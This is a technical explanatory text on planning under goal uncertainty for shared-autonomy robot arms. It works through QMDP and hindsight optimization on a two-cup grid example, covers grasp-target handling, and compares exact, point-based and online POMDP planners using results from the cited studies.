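To compare actions by their expected cost, the planner needs the cost of everything that follows the next step. This is difficult to calculate because it depends on what the operator will do and what the robot will learn from it. Javdani and colleagues avoid most of the difficulty with an approximation called QMDP, or hindsight optimization, which needs only the costs for a robot that already knows the goal.

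### Swapping the minimum and the average

Let *J*(*π*, *g*) be the expected total cost from the present position if the robot follows policy *π* and the operator wants goal *g*. The robot doesn't know *g*, so it needs one policy that does well on average. The lowest cost it can achieve with belief *b* is

*V*\*(*b*) = min over *π* of Σ *b*(*g*) *J*(*π*, *g*).

A policy can react differently to every sequence of future inputs, which makes this minimum hard to find. QMDP swaps the minimum and the sum:

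*V*QMDP(*b*) = Σ *b*(*g*) [min over *π* of *J*(*π*, *g*)] = Σ *b*(*g*) *V*(*x*, *g*).

Each goal now has its own best policy, and *V*(*x*, *g*) is the ordinary cost-to-go of a robot that knows the operator wants *g*. The robot still has to choose its next action without knowing the goal, so the planner applies the swap only to what follows that action:

*Q*(*b*, *u*, *a*) = Σ *b*(*g*) *Q*(*x*, *g*, *u*, *a*).

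Here *Q*(*x*, *g*, *u*, *a*) is the cost of taking action *a* after input *u*, plus the lowest cost-to-go for *g* from the resulting state. The robot takes the action with the lowest *Q*(*b*, *u*, *a*). It plans as if the goal will become known immediately after the step.

QMDP never overestimates the true cost. For any policy *π* and any goal *g*, *J*(*π*, *g*) is at least *V*(*x*, *g*), because no policy can beat the best one for that goal. Multiplying by *b*(*g*) and adding up over the goals gives

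Σ *b*(*g*) *J*(*π*, *g*) ≥ Σ *b*(*g*) *V*(*x*, *g*).

This holds for every policy, including the one that achieves *V*\*(*b*), so *V*\*(*b*) ≥ *V*QMDP(*b*). Restricting the argument to policies that start with action *a* proves the same for *Q*(*b*, *u*, *a*). *Acting under Uncertainty for Information Gathering and Shared Autonomy* (Javdani, 2017) explains the result by noting that a robot that will soon know the goal does not need to hedge.

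The gap can be large. Suppose the gripper is at (0, 4), two steps from each cup, and the belief is split evenly between them. *V*QMDP is 2. The lowest *Q* of any action is 3, because the robot must take one step before the goal is supposedly revealed. But if the operator has let go of the joystick for good, nothing will reveal the goal. The robot must then try one cup and, if it is the wrong one, go back four steps to the other, so the true expected cost is 0.5 × 2 + 0.5 × 6 = 4.

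### The two cups

The table gives *Q*(*b*, *u*, *a*) for the grid, where each step costs 1 whatever the input. The robot can also wait one turn at the same cost. A step forward from (0, 4) would overshoot both cups, so the table leaves it out.

| Gripper | Probability of left cup | Forward | Left | Right | Wait |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | 0.5 | 6 | 7 | 7 | 7 |
| (0, 0) | 0.881 | 6 | 6.24 | 7.76 | 7 |
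| (0, 4) | 0.5 | – | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| (0, 4) | 0.881 | – | 2.24 | 3.76 | 3 |

At the start, a forward step leaves 5 steps to either cup, so the expected total is 1 + 5 = 6 steps whatever the belief. A left step leaves 5 steps to the left cup and 7 to the right one, so with an even belief the expected total is 1 + 0.5 × 5 + 0.5 × 7 = 7 steps. If the operator pushes left once, the left cup's probability rises to 0.881 and the expected total for a left step falls to 6.24, which is still more than the 6 for a forward step.

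Until the gripper is level with the cups, a forward step is on a shortest route to both, so the robot goes forward on each of the first four turns, however often the operator pushes left. This saves time but would probably annoy the operator. A small penalty *λ* for deviating from the input changes the result. After the first left push, going forward has a cost of 6 + *λ* and going left has a cost of 6.24, so the robot follows the push if *λ* is more than 0.24.

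At (0, 4), no action helps with both cups, and with an even belief all three actions have an expected cost of 3. Waiting is the better way to break this tie, because a sudden move to one side would look arbitrary to the operator. The robot moves left when the left cup's probability *p* is 0.881, but any value above 0.5 is enough, since a left step has an expected cost of 4 − 2*p* and waiting has a cost of 3. The grid exaggerates this sensitivity because the gripper has to move a whole cell or not at all. On a real arm with a penalty for deviating from the operator's input, a probability of 0.51 produces only a slight drift.

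QMDP's assumption that the goal will soon become known is most plausible where the choice of cup matters. At the start, nearly half of the operator's pushes are forward and give no information about the cup, but the robot doesn't need any yet. At (0, 4), nearly all the pushes go to one side, which helps identify the cup. Javdani considers QMDP suitable for shared autonomy for this reason and because the operator is steering all the time, even though QMDP never acts to learn the goal.

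### Where the two names come from

*Learning Policies for Partially Observable Environments* (Littman, Cassandra and Kaelbling, 1995) introduced QMDP for POMDPs in general. The name refers to the *Q* values of the underlying MDP, which is the same problem with a fully observable state.

Hindsight optimization began in the control of communication networks. *A framework for simulation-based network control via hindsight optimization* (Chong, Givan and Chang, 2000) uses traffic models to generate many possible traces of future network behaviour. To evaluate an action, the controller calculates the best result it could achieve on each trace if it knew the whole trace in advance, then averages the results. Chang's *On-line sampling-based control for network queueing problems* presents the technique as one of two sampling methods for MDPs, including those whose state is partly hidden. *Probabilistic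 Planning via Determinization in Hindsight* (Yoon, Fern and colleagues, 2008) applies it to planning with random outcomes. It beat several other planners on many problems, though the paper also gives examples where it goes wrong.

QMDP assumes that the hidden state will be known after the next step but that later random events will remain unpredictable. Hindsight optimization assumes that those events are also known in advance.

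Suppose an arm moves forward for one step and then has to pass through one of two gaps. Something blocks one at random just as the gripper arrives. Passing through the open gap costs 2, and choosing the blocked one costs 6. Nothing is hidden before the gripper arrives, so QMDP gives the correct expected cost from there, 4. Hindsight optimization gives 2 because the planner knows which gap to avoid on every trace.

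In Javdani and colleagues' system, the arm moves exactly as commanded, and the cost calculation leaves out the operator's later inputs. Only the goal is uncertain, so each "trace" is one possible goal, and QMDP and hindsight optimization give the same average. If the calculation included an operator who steers at random, the two methods would again give different results, because QMDP would average over the operator's inputs, while hindsight optimization would plan as if the robot knew them all in advance.

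### What the operator does in the calculation

Calculating *Q*(*x*, *g*, *u*, *a*) requires an assumption about the operator's inputs during the rest of the movement. The thesis describes several.

- **The operator steers at random, as in the operator model.** This is the standard QMDP calculation. The software samples an input, works out how the robot would respond, moves the simulated arm, and repeats until the end of the task. It needs many such simulations for each goal.
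- **The operator always gives the likeliest input.** One simulation per goal is enough, but the estimate depends heavily on the accuracy of that single prediction.
- **The operator lets go and the robot finishes alone.** For many cost functions, a formula gives the result without any simulation.
- **The robot stops helping and the operator finishes alone.** With a small number of positions and inputs, the software can calculate these costs before the task starts.

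The computing times differ greatly. For three objects, a five-second movement, and 50 updates a second, each simulated movement has 250 steps. With 100 samples for each object, the software has to simulate 75,000 steps every 20 milliseconds and choose a robot action at each one. Using only the most likely input reduces this to 750 steps. If the robot finishes alone and each object has 16 grasp poses, the software only has to evaluate a formula for 48 distances.

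Assuming that the operator always gives the most probable input also overestimates how well they steer. In the maximum-entropy model with ordinary values, the most probable input is always an optimal one, so the predicted operator never makes a mistake. If the operator's commands also move the arm, the planner's predictions will include progress that a person with a tremor may not make.

The Javdani studies therefore let the robot finish alone. With their distance cost, suppose the arm moves straight toward the target at speed *v*, and let *α* be the cost per second beyond distance *δ*. Adding up the cost along the way gives

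- *V* = (*α*/*v*)(*d* − *δ*/2) when *d* is greater than *δ*,
- *V* = *α* *d*² / (2*δ**v*) when *d* is *δ* or less.

With *α* = 1, *δ* = 10 cm and *v* = 10 cm per second, a gripper 60 cm from the target has a cost-to-go of 5.5. Travel time alone would give 6, but the last 10 cm count for half as much. This calculation takes so little computing that the system could run at 50 updates a second. According to Javdani, POMDP solvers for continuous actions took several seconds to select one action, and a gripper moving at 10 cm per second would travel 20 cm or more in that time.

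Letting the robot finish alone also prevents a bad operator model from distorting the cost estimates. The model can still distort the belief, but its error enters the calculation only once.

The assumption is also false at almost every step, since the operator usually keeps steering. In the 2017 formulation, where the operator's command and the robot's action both move the arm, it can even break the guarantee that QMDP never overestimates. For example, if the robot alone would take 6 seconds to move 60 cm and the operator adds 5 cm per second in the same direction, the movement takes 4 seconds. This error probably does little harm, because the planner only has to rank the next actions correctly, and an error that affects them all equally doesn't change the ranking.

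A more serious problem is that the planner doesn't account for the operator's future effort, so it may leave the operator with an awkward wrist rotation in another control mode. Assuming in the calculation that the operator will finish the task alone would correct this, because actions that complete the hard parts early would then score higher. But this requires a credible model of how much effort each part takes, and it is much harder to compute for an arm that moves continuously.

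### From a list of actions to a direction

On the grid, the planner compares three or four actions. A real arm can move at any velocity, and Javdani and colleagues note that it is often impossible to calculate the best one directly. Their system instead follows the slope of *Q*(*b*, *u*, *a*) downhill. Since *Q*(*b*, *u*, *a*) is a weighted sum over the goals, so is its slope:

∇*Q*(*b*, *u*, *a*) = Σ *b*(*g*) ∇*Q*(*x*, *g*, *u*, *a*),

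where ∇ stands for the slope with respect to the robot's velocity. Beyond *δ*, the distance cost falls equally fast toward every goal. The assistance is then proportional to

Σ *b*(*g*) *n*(*g*),

where *n*(*g*) is an arrow of length 1 that points from the gripper to goal *g*. In the earlier formula *a* = *u* − *G*/2, this sum, times a constant, supplies the correction −*G*/2 that the robot adds to the operator's command.

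Two cups are 10 cm apart, and the gripper is in front of the point midway between them. The table shows the length of the sum in each direction, where 1 is the full assistance the robot would give if it were certain of the goal. These values leave out the slowdown within *δ*.

| Distance from the midpoint | Even belief | Left cup at 0.881 |
|---|---|---|
| 60 cm | 1.00 forward | 1.00 forward, 0.06 left |
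| 10 cm | 0.89 forward | 0.89 forward, 0.34 left |
| 0 cm | 0 | 0.76 left |

At 60 cm, the arrows are nearly parallel, so the robot gives almost full assistance without knowing anything about the goal. At the midpoint, they point in opposite directions and cancel if both goals are equally likely. Otherwise, the assistance there is proportional to the difference between the two probabilities, which is 0.881 − 0.119 ≈ 0.76 here.

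The same sum also applies to rotation. If grasping one mug requires the wrist to be at 30 degrees and grasping another requires 60, turning from 0 to 30 degrees helps with both. In the food-spearing study, the robot could turn the fork and move toward all the pieces of food at once, and participants said this early help was the most useful.

### The confidence gate

Averaging over goals isn't unique to POMDP-based systems. Chen, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Shared Autonomy Assisted by Impedance-Driven Anisotropic Guidance Field*, train a separate policy for each goal from recorded demonstrations. Their robot's command is the sum of what these policies recommend, weighted by the probability of each goal:

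*a*(robot) = Σ *b*(*g*) *a*(*g*).

If each policy moves the arm straight toward its goal at the same speed, this is the same weighted sum as before. But Chen and colleagues then blend it with the operator's command:

*a* = (1 − *β*) *u* + *β* *a*(robot).

In this formula, *β* is the robot's share of the command, not the rationality parameter. It depends on confidence. Chen and colleagues follow Jain and Argall in measuring confidence as the gap between the probabilities of the two most likely goals. If *β* also follows Jain and Argall's rule, the robot gives no help until the gap reaches 0.3.

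When the gripper is 60 cm from the cups and the belief is even, both policies would move it forward, as would their average. But the gap between the two goals' probabilities is zero, so the gate blocks the assistance. An expected-cost planner with the same probabilities and policy outputs would give almost full assistance. When a blending system already averages over goals, this gate accounts for most of the difference between the two approaches. Systems that compute assistance only for the most likely goal differ more, because they don't check whether the other goals call for the same next action.

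When the robot's share is 70%, blending carries out only 30% of the operator's joystick push, whereas the Javdani formula keeps the whole push and adds its correction.

Chen and colleagues use confidence a second time, to control how the arm feels to push. When confidence is below a threshold, the controller resists the operator's motion by an amount proportional to

*d*₁ − *d*₂ cos *θ*,

where *θ* is the angle between the operator's push and the robot's intended direction. Pushing with the robot therefore meets the least resistance. *d*₁ is constant and *d*₂ rises from zero, when confidence is zero, to *d*₁ at the threshold. Above the threshold, the controller stops resisting and pulls the arm toward the blended command's target position instead, most strongly when the operator pushes in the robot's intended direction.

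This lets the operator feel what the robot has inferred, and 10 of the 12 participants in the study preferred it to blending alone or no assistance. But when the belief is split evenly between the two cups, *d*₂ is zero and the arm resists equally in every direction, so pushing away from both cups feels the same as pushing toward them.

A builder who wants to keep a gate could base it on how closely the directions to the goals agree, as measured by the length of Σ *b*(*g*) *n*(*g*). This length is close to 1 when both cups are far ahead and zero when the gripper is halfway between them with an even belief. The system would still hold back when help could be wrong, but not merely because it is uncertain which goal the user has.

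### Hauser's planner and squared distance

Before the POMDP formulation, Hauser built a planner that averaged over goals. Its predictor first estimates the type of task, such as reaching or grasping, and then continuous details such as target position. It represents its uncertainty as a mixture of Gaussians (bell curves). The planner also avoids collisions, which the Javdani distance cost does not account for. In Hauser's simulations, the system reached fixed targets faster and tracked moving ones more closely than comparable techniques.

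Hauser's choice of squared distance as the cost makes the averaging easy. If *m* = Σ *b*(*g*) *g* is the average position of the goals, weighted by probability, then

Σ *b*(*g*) |*x* − *g*|² = |*x* − *m*|² + constant.

The constant measures how spread out the goals are and doesn't depend on where the arm goes, so a planner can replace any number of goals with one point. Heading for that point is sensible as long as the goals lie in roughly the same direction.

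When goals are far apart, minimizing expected cost can leave the robot between them. Suppose two cups stand 40 cm apart, the left one has a probability of 0.6, and the operator gives no input. Under squared distance, the expected cost is lowest at the average position, 16 cm from the left cup, where there is nothing to grasp. Under plain distance, it is lowest at the left cup itself. The Javdani cost is quadratic within *δ* of a target and linear beyond it, so its minimum falls between these two positions, 6.7 cm from the left cup when *δ* = 10 cm. If the left cup's probability rises to 0.881, the minimum is 4.8 cm from that cup under squared distance and 1.4 cm under the Javdani cost.

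Squared distance also gives distant goals too much influence, because its slope grows with distance. Suppose an object 10 cm to the left has a probability of 0.881 of being the goal, and another 80 cm to the right has a probability of 0.119. The pull to the left is proportional to 0.881 × 10 = 8.8, and the pull to the right to 0.119 × 80 = 9.5, so the arm moves away from the object that the operator most likely wants. Under plain distance, the pulls are 0.881 and 0.119, so the arm moves left.

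Hauser's planner and QMDP also differ in what they assume the robot will learn about the user's goal. Hauser's planner optimises the trajectory as if the robot will learn nothing more, and QMDP as if it will know the goal after one step. For a given cost function, the first assumption can't give a cost below the true one, because the robot could always ignore the user's future inputs, and the second can't give a cost above it.

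On the grid, with a cost of 1 per step and an even belief, a robot that will learn nothing more has to visit one cup and then, if necessary, the other. It arrives after 6 or 10 steps, an average of 8 whether it first moves forward or to one side, so it has no reason to prefer forward. QMDP gives moving forward an expected cost of 6, against 7 for moving to one side, because a robot that expects to learn the goal benefits from keeping both cups within easy reach. Squared distance would also send the arm forward, but only to reach the average position at (0, 4), where it would stop until new input arrived.

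### Several ways to grasp one object

An object usually has many acceptable grasp poses, and Javdani and colleagues illustrate their method with a ball that has 16. Each pose is a target with its own cost-to-go, which the planner has to combine into one cost-to-go for the goal. Averaging would be a mistake here. If a mug has one grasp on its left side and one on its right, the average direction leads straight into the mug. The operator's goal is uncertain, but the robot is free to choose the pose, so the planner takes the minimum over targets and then averages over goals:

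*V*(*x*, *g*) = min over *κ* of *V*(*x*, *κ*),

where *κ* is a target of goal *g*.

Javdani and colleagues give each step the cost it has for whichever target has the lowest cost-to-go afterwards. Working backward from the end of the movement, they then prove that the minimum total cost equals the cost of the best plan for a single target. If this holds from the next position onward, the total cost of taking a step is the step's cost for one target plus the cost-to-go to that same target. This total can't be lower than the cost of the best single-target plan, and they argue that the minimum can't be higher because the robot could choose the best target now and stay with it.

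The second half of this proof needs a condition that is missing from the theorem. Suppose only one step is possible, and it costs 10 for target A and nothing for target B. After the step, the cost-to-go is 1 for A and 2 for B. Going to B costs 2 in total, but the rule gives 11 because it uses the step cost of the target with the lower cost-to-go after the step, which is A. The distance cost avoids this problem because the nearer target has both the lower step cost and the lower cost-to-go. A builder who adds a cost for awkward wrist angles can also avoid it by having the robot commit to one target and use that target's costs throughout.

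The theorem also requires the arm to move predictably. Suppose a step of cost 1 leaves the gripper one step from one target grasp and three from the other, with each equally likely to be the nearer. The expected cost of reaching either target is then 1 + 2 = 3. A robot that chooses its grasp after seeing where the gripper ends up has a cost of only 1 + 1 = 2, so the minimum over targets would overestimate the cost.

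For predicting the operator's input, the software uses the soft minimum:

*V*soft(*x*, *g*) = −log Σ exp(−*V*soft(*x*, *κ*)),

where the sum runs over the targets of *g*, and the same rule gives *Q*soft. The proof is a matter of counting routes. In the maximum-entropy model, exp(−*V*soft(*x*, *κ*)) is the total weight of all routes from *x* to *κ*. Adding these weights over the targets gives the total weight of all routes to the goal, and the negative logarithm turns it back into a cost. The probability of an input is the weight of all routes that start with it, to any of the targets, divided by this total.

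If two targets each have a cost-to-go of 2, their minimum is 2 and their soft minimum is −log(2*e*⁻²) ≈ 2 − 0.69 = 1.31. A second, equally good grasp doesn't save the robot any time, but it gives the operator twice as many ways to reach the object.

An object doesn't become more probable just because it has more grasps. If the software lists the same pose twice, *V*soft and *Q*soft both fall by 0.69, so their difference and the probability of every input stay the same. Duplicate goals do distort the belief, so listing a possible duplicate as a target is safer than listing it as a goal.

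Taking the minimum over targets can also produce help the operator doesn't want. Suppose the rim of a mug is two steps away and its handle is three, and the operator wants the handle because the mug is hot. The software correctly treats pushes toward the handle as evidence for the mug, but then helps the arm toward the rim. More evidence only strengthens this help, because the belief covers objects, not grasps. When people care how the robot holds an object, the builder should list the grasps as separate goals, even though they will be harder to tell apart.

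## When a more exact planner is worth its cost

QMDP ignores how later inputs will change what the robot knows. An exact planner considers each input the operator might give next, the belief that would follow, the best action for that belief, and so on to the end of the movement:

*V*\*(*x*, *b*) = Σ *p*(*u* | *x*, *b*) × min over *a* of [*C* + *V*\*(*x*′, *b*ᵤ)].

The sum is over the inputs. *p*(*u* | *x*, *b*) is the operator model averaged over the goals, *C* is the expected cost of the step, and *b*ᵤ is the belief after input *u*.

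### What exactness adds on the grid

Suppose the gripper is at (0, 4), midway between the cups, the robot's belief is split evenly between them, and the operator keeps pushing. Reaching a cup shows the robot whether it is the one the operator wants. At *β* = 1, each push points toward the wanted cup with probability 0.881, so the robot steps in the direction of the first push. The second push agrees with the first with probability 0.79, and the robot then continues to that cup, which is the wrong one 1.8% of the time. Otherwise the two pushes cancel out, and the belief is even again, with the gripper one step from one cup and three from the other.

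In that position, QMDP gives going on, waiting and turning back the same expected cost, 3. The exact planner goes on to the nearer cup, because arriving there settles the question. Its expected cost from (0, 4) is

1 + 0.79 × 1.07 + 0.21 × 3 = 2.48 steps.

A QMDP robot that waits whenever actions tie needs 2.57 steps, so exact planning saves less than a tenth of a step here. The saving is small because the operator's pushes arrive whatever the robot does.

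The calculation was short because the gripper was almost there. In general, a plan for one turn has to name an action for each of the three possible pushes, so there are 3³ = 27 plans. There are 531,441 plans for two turns and about 4 × 10¹⁸ for three. Solvers can discard most of them. With two cups, the expected cost of any one plan is a straight line in the probability *p* of the left cup:

*p* × (cost if left) + (1 − *p*) × (cost if right).

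Only the plans whose lines are lowest for some value of *p* matter, and a solver can store those for each cell.

A real arm has infinitely many positions, each of which would need its own set of lines, and it can move at infinitely many velocities. Javdani and colleagues say they could not solve for the optimal action because these states and actions are continuous.

### Hard even without continuous movement

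Dividing the workspace into cells does not make the general problem easy. *A Computational Decision Theory for Interactive Assistants* (Fern and Tadepalli, 2010) studies the hidden-goal Markov decision process. As in the two-cup problem, only the person's goal is hidden, and it never changes. The person and an assistant take turns acting. The person follows a known policy for each goal, which may be random and need not be good. The assistant acts to maximize expected total reward over a fixed number of turns.

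Fern and Tadepalli proved that finding the best assistance is PSPACE-complete, even if every action has a predictable result. PSPACE is the class of problems a computer can solve using memory that grows at most polynomially with the problem's size, however long it takes. PSPACE-complete problems are the hardest in the class, and no known algorithm solves them in polynomial time.

The proof turns a standard PSPACE-complete problem into an assistance problem. The original problem is to decide whether a logical formula can always be made true when some variables may take any value and others can be chosen in response. An example is whether every *x* has a *y* for which both "*x* or *y*" and "not *x* or not *y*" hold. In the assistance version, the person secretly picks one of these two clauses as the goal and sets *x* at random. The assistant then sets *y* and earns 1 if the secret clause is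 true. It can always earn 1 by setting *y* to the opposite of *x*, which satisfies both clauses. If it had to set *y* first, one clause would sometimes fail, and its expected reward would be at most 0.75. An assistant can be sure of earning 1 exactly when the formula is true, so a fast method for optimal assistance would also be a fast method for deciding such formulas.

This person's actions reveal almost nothing about the goal until it is too late to use the information, and Fern and Tadepalli call such cases "quite pathological". Someone steering toward a cup, by contrast, gives evidence of the goal throughout the movement. The theorem rules out a fast method that works for every assistance problem (unless every problem in PSPACE turns out to be easy), but helping someone reach one of two cups on a table may still be simple.

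### A guarantee for a greedy helper

Fern and Tadepalli then restricted the problem to help that can do no harm. Before each time the person acts, the assistant prepares for one possible action, for example by opening a door. If that action suits the person's goal, the person takes it and the assistant earns a reward of 1. Otherwise, the person does something else without any added penalty. Finding the best policy is still PSPACE-complete when the environment is random, but a simple policy has a performance guarantee.

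The greedy helper keeps a list of the goals consistent with everything the person has done. It suggests the action that suits the largest share of them, weighted by prior probability. The average number of suggestions the person rejects is at most the entropy of the prior in bits. With eight equally likely rooms, the person rejects at most three suggestions on average, regardless of how long the walk is.

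Each rejection at least halves the total prior probability of the goals still on the list:

- If the suggestion suited at least half of that probability, the rejection removes all of those goals.
- If it suited less than half, so did the action that the person took instead, because the helper had suggested the most widely suitable one. Only goals that this action suits stay on the list.

After *n* rejections, the goals still on the list have a total prior probability of at most 2⁻ⁿ. The true goal is always on the list, so its prior probability *p*(*g*) is also at most 2⁻ⁿ, which means *n* is at most −log₂ *p*(*g*). Averaging this bound over the goals shows that the expected number of rejections is at most the entropy of the prior. Fern and Tadepalli also constructed a problem with equally likely goals in which every assistant averages at least half as many rejections as this bound, so better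 planning could at most halve the number on that problem.

A robot arm breaks two of the conditions. The first is that a wrong guess by the assistant doesn't set the person back. Opening an unneeded door meets this condition, but a step toward the wrong cup adds two steps to the journey. The second is that the person never acts against their own goal. In the maximum-entropy model, every push has some probability under every goal, so no goal is ever ruled out and the halving argument fails. The bound shows that greedy help can be nearly as good as help from an assistant that knows the goal, but it doesn't guarantee this for QMDP on an arm.

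### Adding some look-ahead

A planner can also look a few turns ahead and use a quick estimate for the rest. Fern, Natarajan and colleagues (2014) tested this with *sparse sampling* in *A Decision-Theoretic Model of Assistance*. For each action, the software samples a few ways the person might respond, updates the belief for each, and repeats this to a fixed depth. It then estimates the rest with a variant of QMDP in which the person finishes the task alone. Computing time grows exponentially with the depth.

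The tests used simulated people in two games. In one, the assistant opened doors for someone crossing a grid of 49 cells. In the other, it helped someone cook one of eight recipes.

| Game | Planner | Actions saved for the person | Computing time per action |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doors | No look-ahead | 54.3% | 0.031 s |
| Doors | Smallest search | 58.8% | 0.097 s |
| Doors | Largest search | 62.3% | 2.61 s |
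| Kitchen | No look-ahead | 63.8% | 0.013 s |
| Kitchen | Largest search | 64.5% | 0.995 s |

The largest search in the door game took 84 times as long as the quick estimate and saved another 8 percentage points. In the kitchen, there was no significant difference. The door result probably overstates the benefit of the search, because the simulated people acted according to the same model that the planner sampled from. A real person would depart from that model, which could do more harm to a planner that relies on the model for more steps.

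### Solving the problem in advance

*Point-based* planners calculate good plans before the task starts, but only for a sample of beliefs. SARSOP, a widely used planner of this kind, starts from the initial belief and samples beliefs that the robot could reach by acting and observing, concentrating on those that a good policy would visit. For each sampled belief, it improves the stored plans by working backward from later beliefs. During the task, the robot only looks up the best stored plan for its current belief.

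The belief has to cover only the goals, which saves a lot of computation. With 25 cells and two cups, the belief has one dimension, but it would have 49 if the gripper's cell were also hidden.

In *Intention-Aware Motion Planning* (2012), Bandyopadhyay, Won and colleagues used SARSOP to plan for a vehicle that meets a pedestrian whose destination is unknown. They compared it with a planner that kept the same belief but acted only on the most likely destination. They ran 4,500 simulations in each setting and tuned the SARSOP planner's rewards so that both planners took about the same time. They counted it as an accident when the vehicle came within a set distance of the pedestrian.

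| Setting | Accidents, likeliest destination | Accidents, SARSOP |
|---|---|---|
| Zebra crossing, no noise | 4.8% | 0% |
| Zebra crossing, high noise | 2.8% | 2.1% |
| Road with four destinations, no noise | 2.5% | 0.3% |
| Road with four destinations, high noise | 5.8% | 5.0% |

In one run at the zebra crossing, the pedestrian reached the point where the two possible paths split, and the belief was almost evenly divided between crossing and walking straight on. The simpler planner kept the vehicle at the same speed because walking straight on was slightly more likely. A second later the pedestrian turned to cross, and the vehicle could no longer stop. With the same belief, the SARSOP policy made the vehicle speed up, and it got past before there was any danger.

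This comparison supports using the whole belief, which QMDP also does. Bandyopadhyay and colleagues did not test QMDP, but it might well have sped up too, because learning the destination one second later would have been too late to brake. Even QMDP's optimistic calculation would therefore include the penalty for a collision.

The main difficulty with planning in advance for a robot arm is that objects move. SARSOP needs a finite set of states, and its stored plans apply to only one arrangement of cups. The method therefore suits a fixed set of light switches better than movable objects on a kitchen table.

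### Searching during the task

*Online* planners search only from the current belief and search again after each step, so they can handle objects that have moved. POMCP builds a tree of possible futures by random simulation, spending more time on branches that look promising. DESPOT fixes a limited number of random futures beforehand and searches for a policy that does well across them. Chen and colleagues, who introduced POMDP-lite, write that POMCP is sometimes too greedy and performs very poorly in the worst case, and that DESPOT's sampling improves worst-case performance.

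Cooperative computer games were an early use of such planning for assistance. CAPIR (Nguyen and colleagues, 2011) and POMCoP (Macindoe and colleagues, 2012) each controlled a teammate that inferred the human player's intentions while helping. Javdani and colleagues describe both as treating the player as a noisy optimiser and choosing the teammate's actions with a POMDP, much as in shared autonomy. But the games have discrete states and actions.

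POMDP-lite takes a cheaper route to the same end. Its algorithm solves an ordinary MDP that averages over the possible hidden values, and adds a bonus for actions likely to change the belief:

bonus = constant × expected value of Σ |*b*′(*g*) − *b*(*g*)|.

After each step, the software updates the belief and solves the MDP again. Chen and colleagues proved that the robot acts near-optimally in all but a limited number of steps, under certain conditions and with a large enough constant. In practice, they tuned the constant to a much smaller value.

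They tested it on RockSample, a standard problem in which a robot crosses a grid of rocks that are good or bad with equal probability. Taking a good rock earns 10 and taking a bad one loses 10. The robot can check a rock from a distance, but the check is less accurate from farther away. The scores are averages, and higher is better. The three online planners had one second per move.

| Planner | 7 × 7 grid, 8 rocks | 11 × 11 grid, 11 rocks | 20 × 20 grid, 20 rocks |
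|---|---|---|---|
| QMDP | 17.55 | 16.10 | too large |
| POMCP | 19.95 | 20.11 | 12.11 |
| DESPOT | 20.80 | 21.12 | 12.56 |
| POMDP-lite | 21.03 | 21.52 | 16.81 |
| SARSOP | 21.47 | 21.56 | too large |

QMDP scored 18% below SARSOP on the smallest grid and 25% below it on the next. QMDP plans as if every rock's quality will be known after the next move, so it assigns no value to checking a rock before walking to it.

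In the two-cup problem, the robot has no comparable action. From the starting cell with an even belief, the next push will change the belief by an average of 0.41, by the measure in the bonus formula, whether the robot first steps forward, left or right. The bonus is the same for all three steps, so it would not affect which of them POMDP-lite chooses. Chen and colleagues name assisting a user whose goal is unknown as a use for their method, but they did not test that use.

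Online search can still work when movement is continuous. *Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes (POMDPs) and Robotics* (Kurniawati, 2021) concludes that sampling-based solvers give up optimality but find good policies for many realistic robot problems with a reasonable amount of computation. For continuous problems, *Learning Attentive Neural Processes for Planning with Pushing Actions* (2025) describes PFT-DPW as a common choice. This tree search represents the belief with particles and gradually adds new actions and observations to the tree. The paper also points out that the particle filter needs an observation model, which is hard to obtain when the relevant properties of an object are unknown. In shared autonomy, the observation model is the operator model, so a better search still depends on a good model of how people steer.

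### What pushing a bottle shows about people

Javdani and colleagues defend QMDP on the grounds that it works well when information is easy to gather. They cite *Pre- and Post-Contact Policy Decomposition for Planar Contact Manipulation Under Uncertainty* (Koval, Pollard and Srinivasa, 2014), in which a robot uses touch sensors to push an object into its grasp. The planner splits the task at the moment of contact. A point-based solver works out in advance what to do after the hand touches the object, and a search during the task finds a path to contact.

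In Koval, Pollard and Srinivasa's journal version (2016), the new planner grasped two simulated objects faster and more often than a QMDP baseline. The citation can still support the claim if the claim emphasizes "easy to gather", because information is hard to gather in this task. Koval, Hsu and colleagues explain in *Configuration Lattices for Planar Contact Manipulation Under Uncertainty* that the robot must deliberately bring a bottle into contact with a sensor to find out where the bottle is. A QMDP robot has no reason to do this, just as it has no reason to check a rock.

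An operator's inputs arrive without such effort, so the size of QMDP's loss in pushing probably doesn't carry over to shared autonomy. A mistaken push can also move the bottle out of reach, whereas an arm that drifts toward the wrong cup can usually come back. Physics is also easier to model than a person, so a planner's long-range predictions are more reliable for pushing a bottle than for helping someone steer.

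The result does carry over when the operator stops giving evidence. Suppose the gripper is at (−1, 4) with an even belief, the operator has let go, and touching the wrong cup has an extra cost of 1. Going to the left cup has an expected cost of 1 + 0.5 × 5 = 3.5. QMDP estimates the cost of waiting at 3, because it assumes that the goal will be known by the next turn. The calculation is the same every turn, so the robot waits forever. An exact planner whose model included the operator's silence would try the left cup. The operator may want the robot to wait, but QMDP would make it wait because of a false assumption about when the goal will be known.

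### Choosing a planner

Before building a more exact planner, a builder can calculate the most steps it could save. An exact planner would need at least as many steps on average as QMDP estimates, and no more than a QMDP robot averages in simulation. At (0, 4), after the first push, the estimate is 2.24 steps and the simulated robot averages 2.57, so no planner could save more than a third of a step on average. This check is reliable only if the simulated operator pauses and makes mistakes as real operators do.

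If the operator steers continuously and wrong moves are easy to undo, QMDP is the sensible choice. At 50 updates a second, a planner has 20 milliseconds for each decision, whereas the online planners in the RockSample tests had one second. Computers have become faster since 2016, so a builder should time current solvers before ruling them out, but they would improve little on QMDP in this case.

Look-ahead helps more when the user gives input rarely and the robot can act to learn the goal. Rare inputs also give the planner more time to compute. If commands come every two seconds, it has two seconds to search, which was nearly enough for the largest search in the door game.

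A slower planner is worth using when a mistake would be serious, such as pouring a drink into the wrong container, even if inputs are frequent. It doesn't have to control every movement. On Bandyopadhyay and colleagues' robot golf cart, the SARSOP policy output a recommended action twice a second, and a simpler controller handled the motor and brakes. Similarly, an arm could use QMDP for the approach and the slower planner only for the decision to pour. If the layout never changes, a point-based planner can make that decision from plans stored in advance. Otherwise, the arm can pause while an online planner searches.

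## Deciding whether to act to learn the goal

Because QMDP never acts to learn the goal, it can waste steps when the operator goes silent.

### What an answer is worth

If the gripper is at (0, 4), the robot assigns each cup the same probability of being the goal, and the operator has let go of the joystick, a robot that commits to one cup needs 4 steps on average.

The robot could instead spend one step on a question, by pausing and prompting the operator to press left or right. At *β* = 1, the press points to the wanted cup with probability 0.881. The robot goes to that cup, two steps away, and 11.9% of the time it then has to cross four steps to the other one. The expected total is

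1 + 2 + 0.119 × 4 = 3.48 steps.

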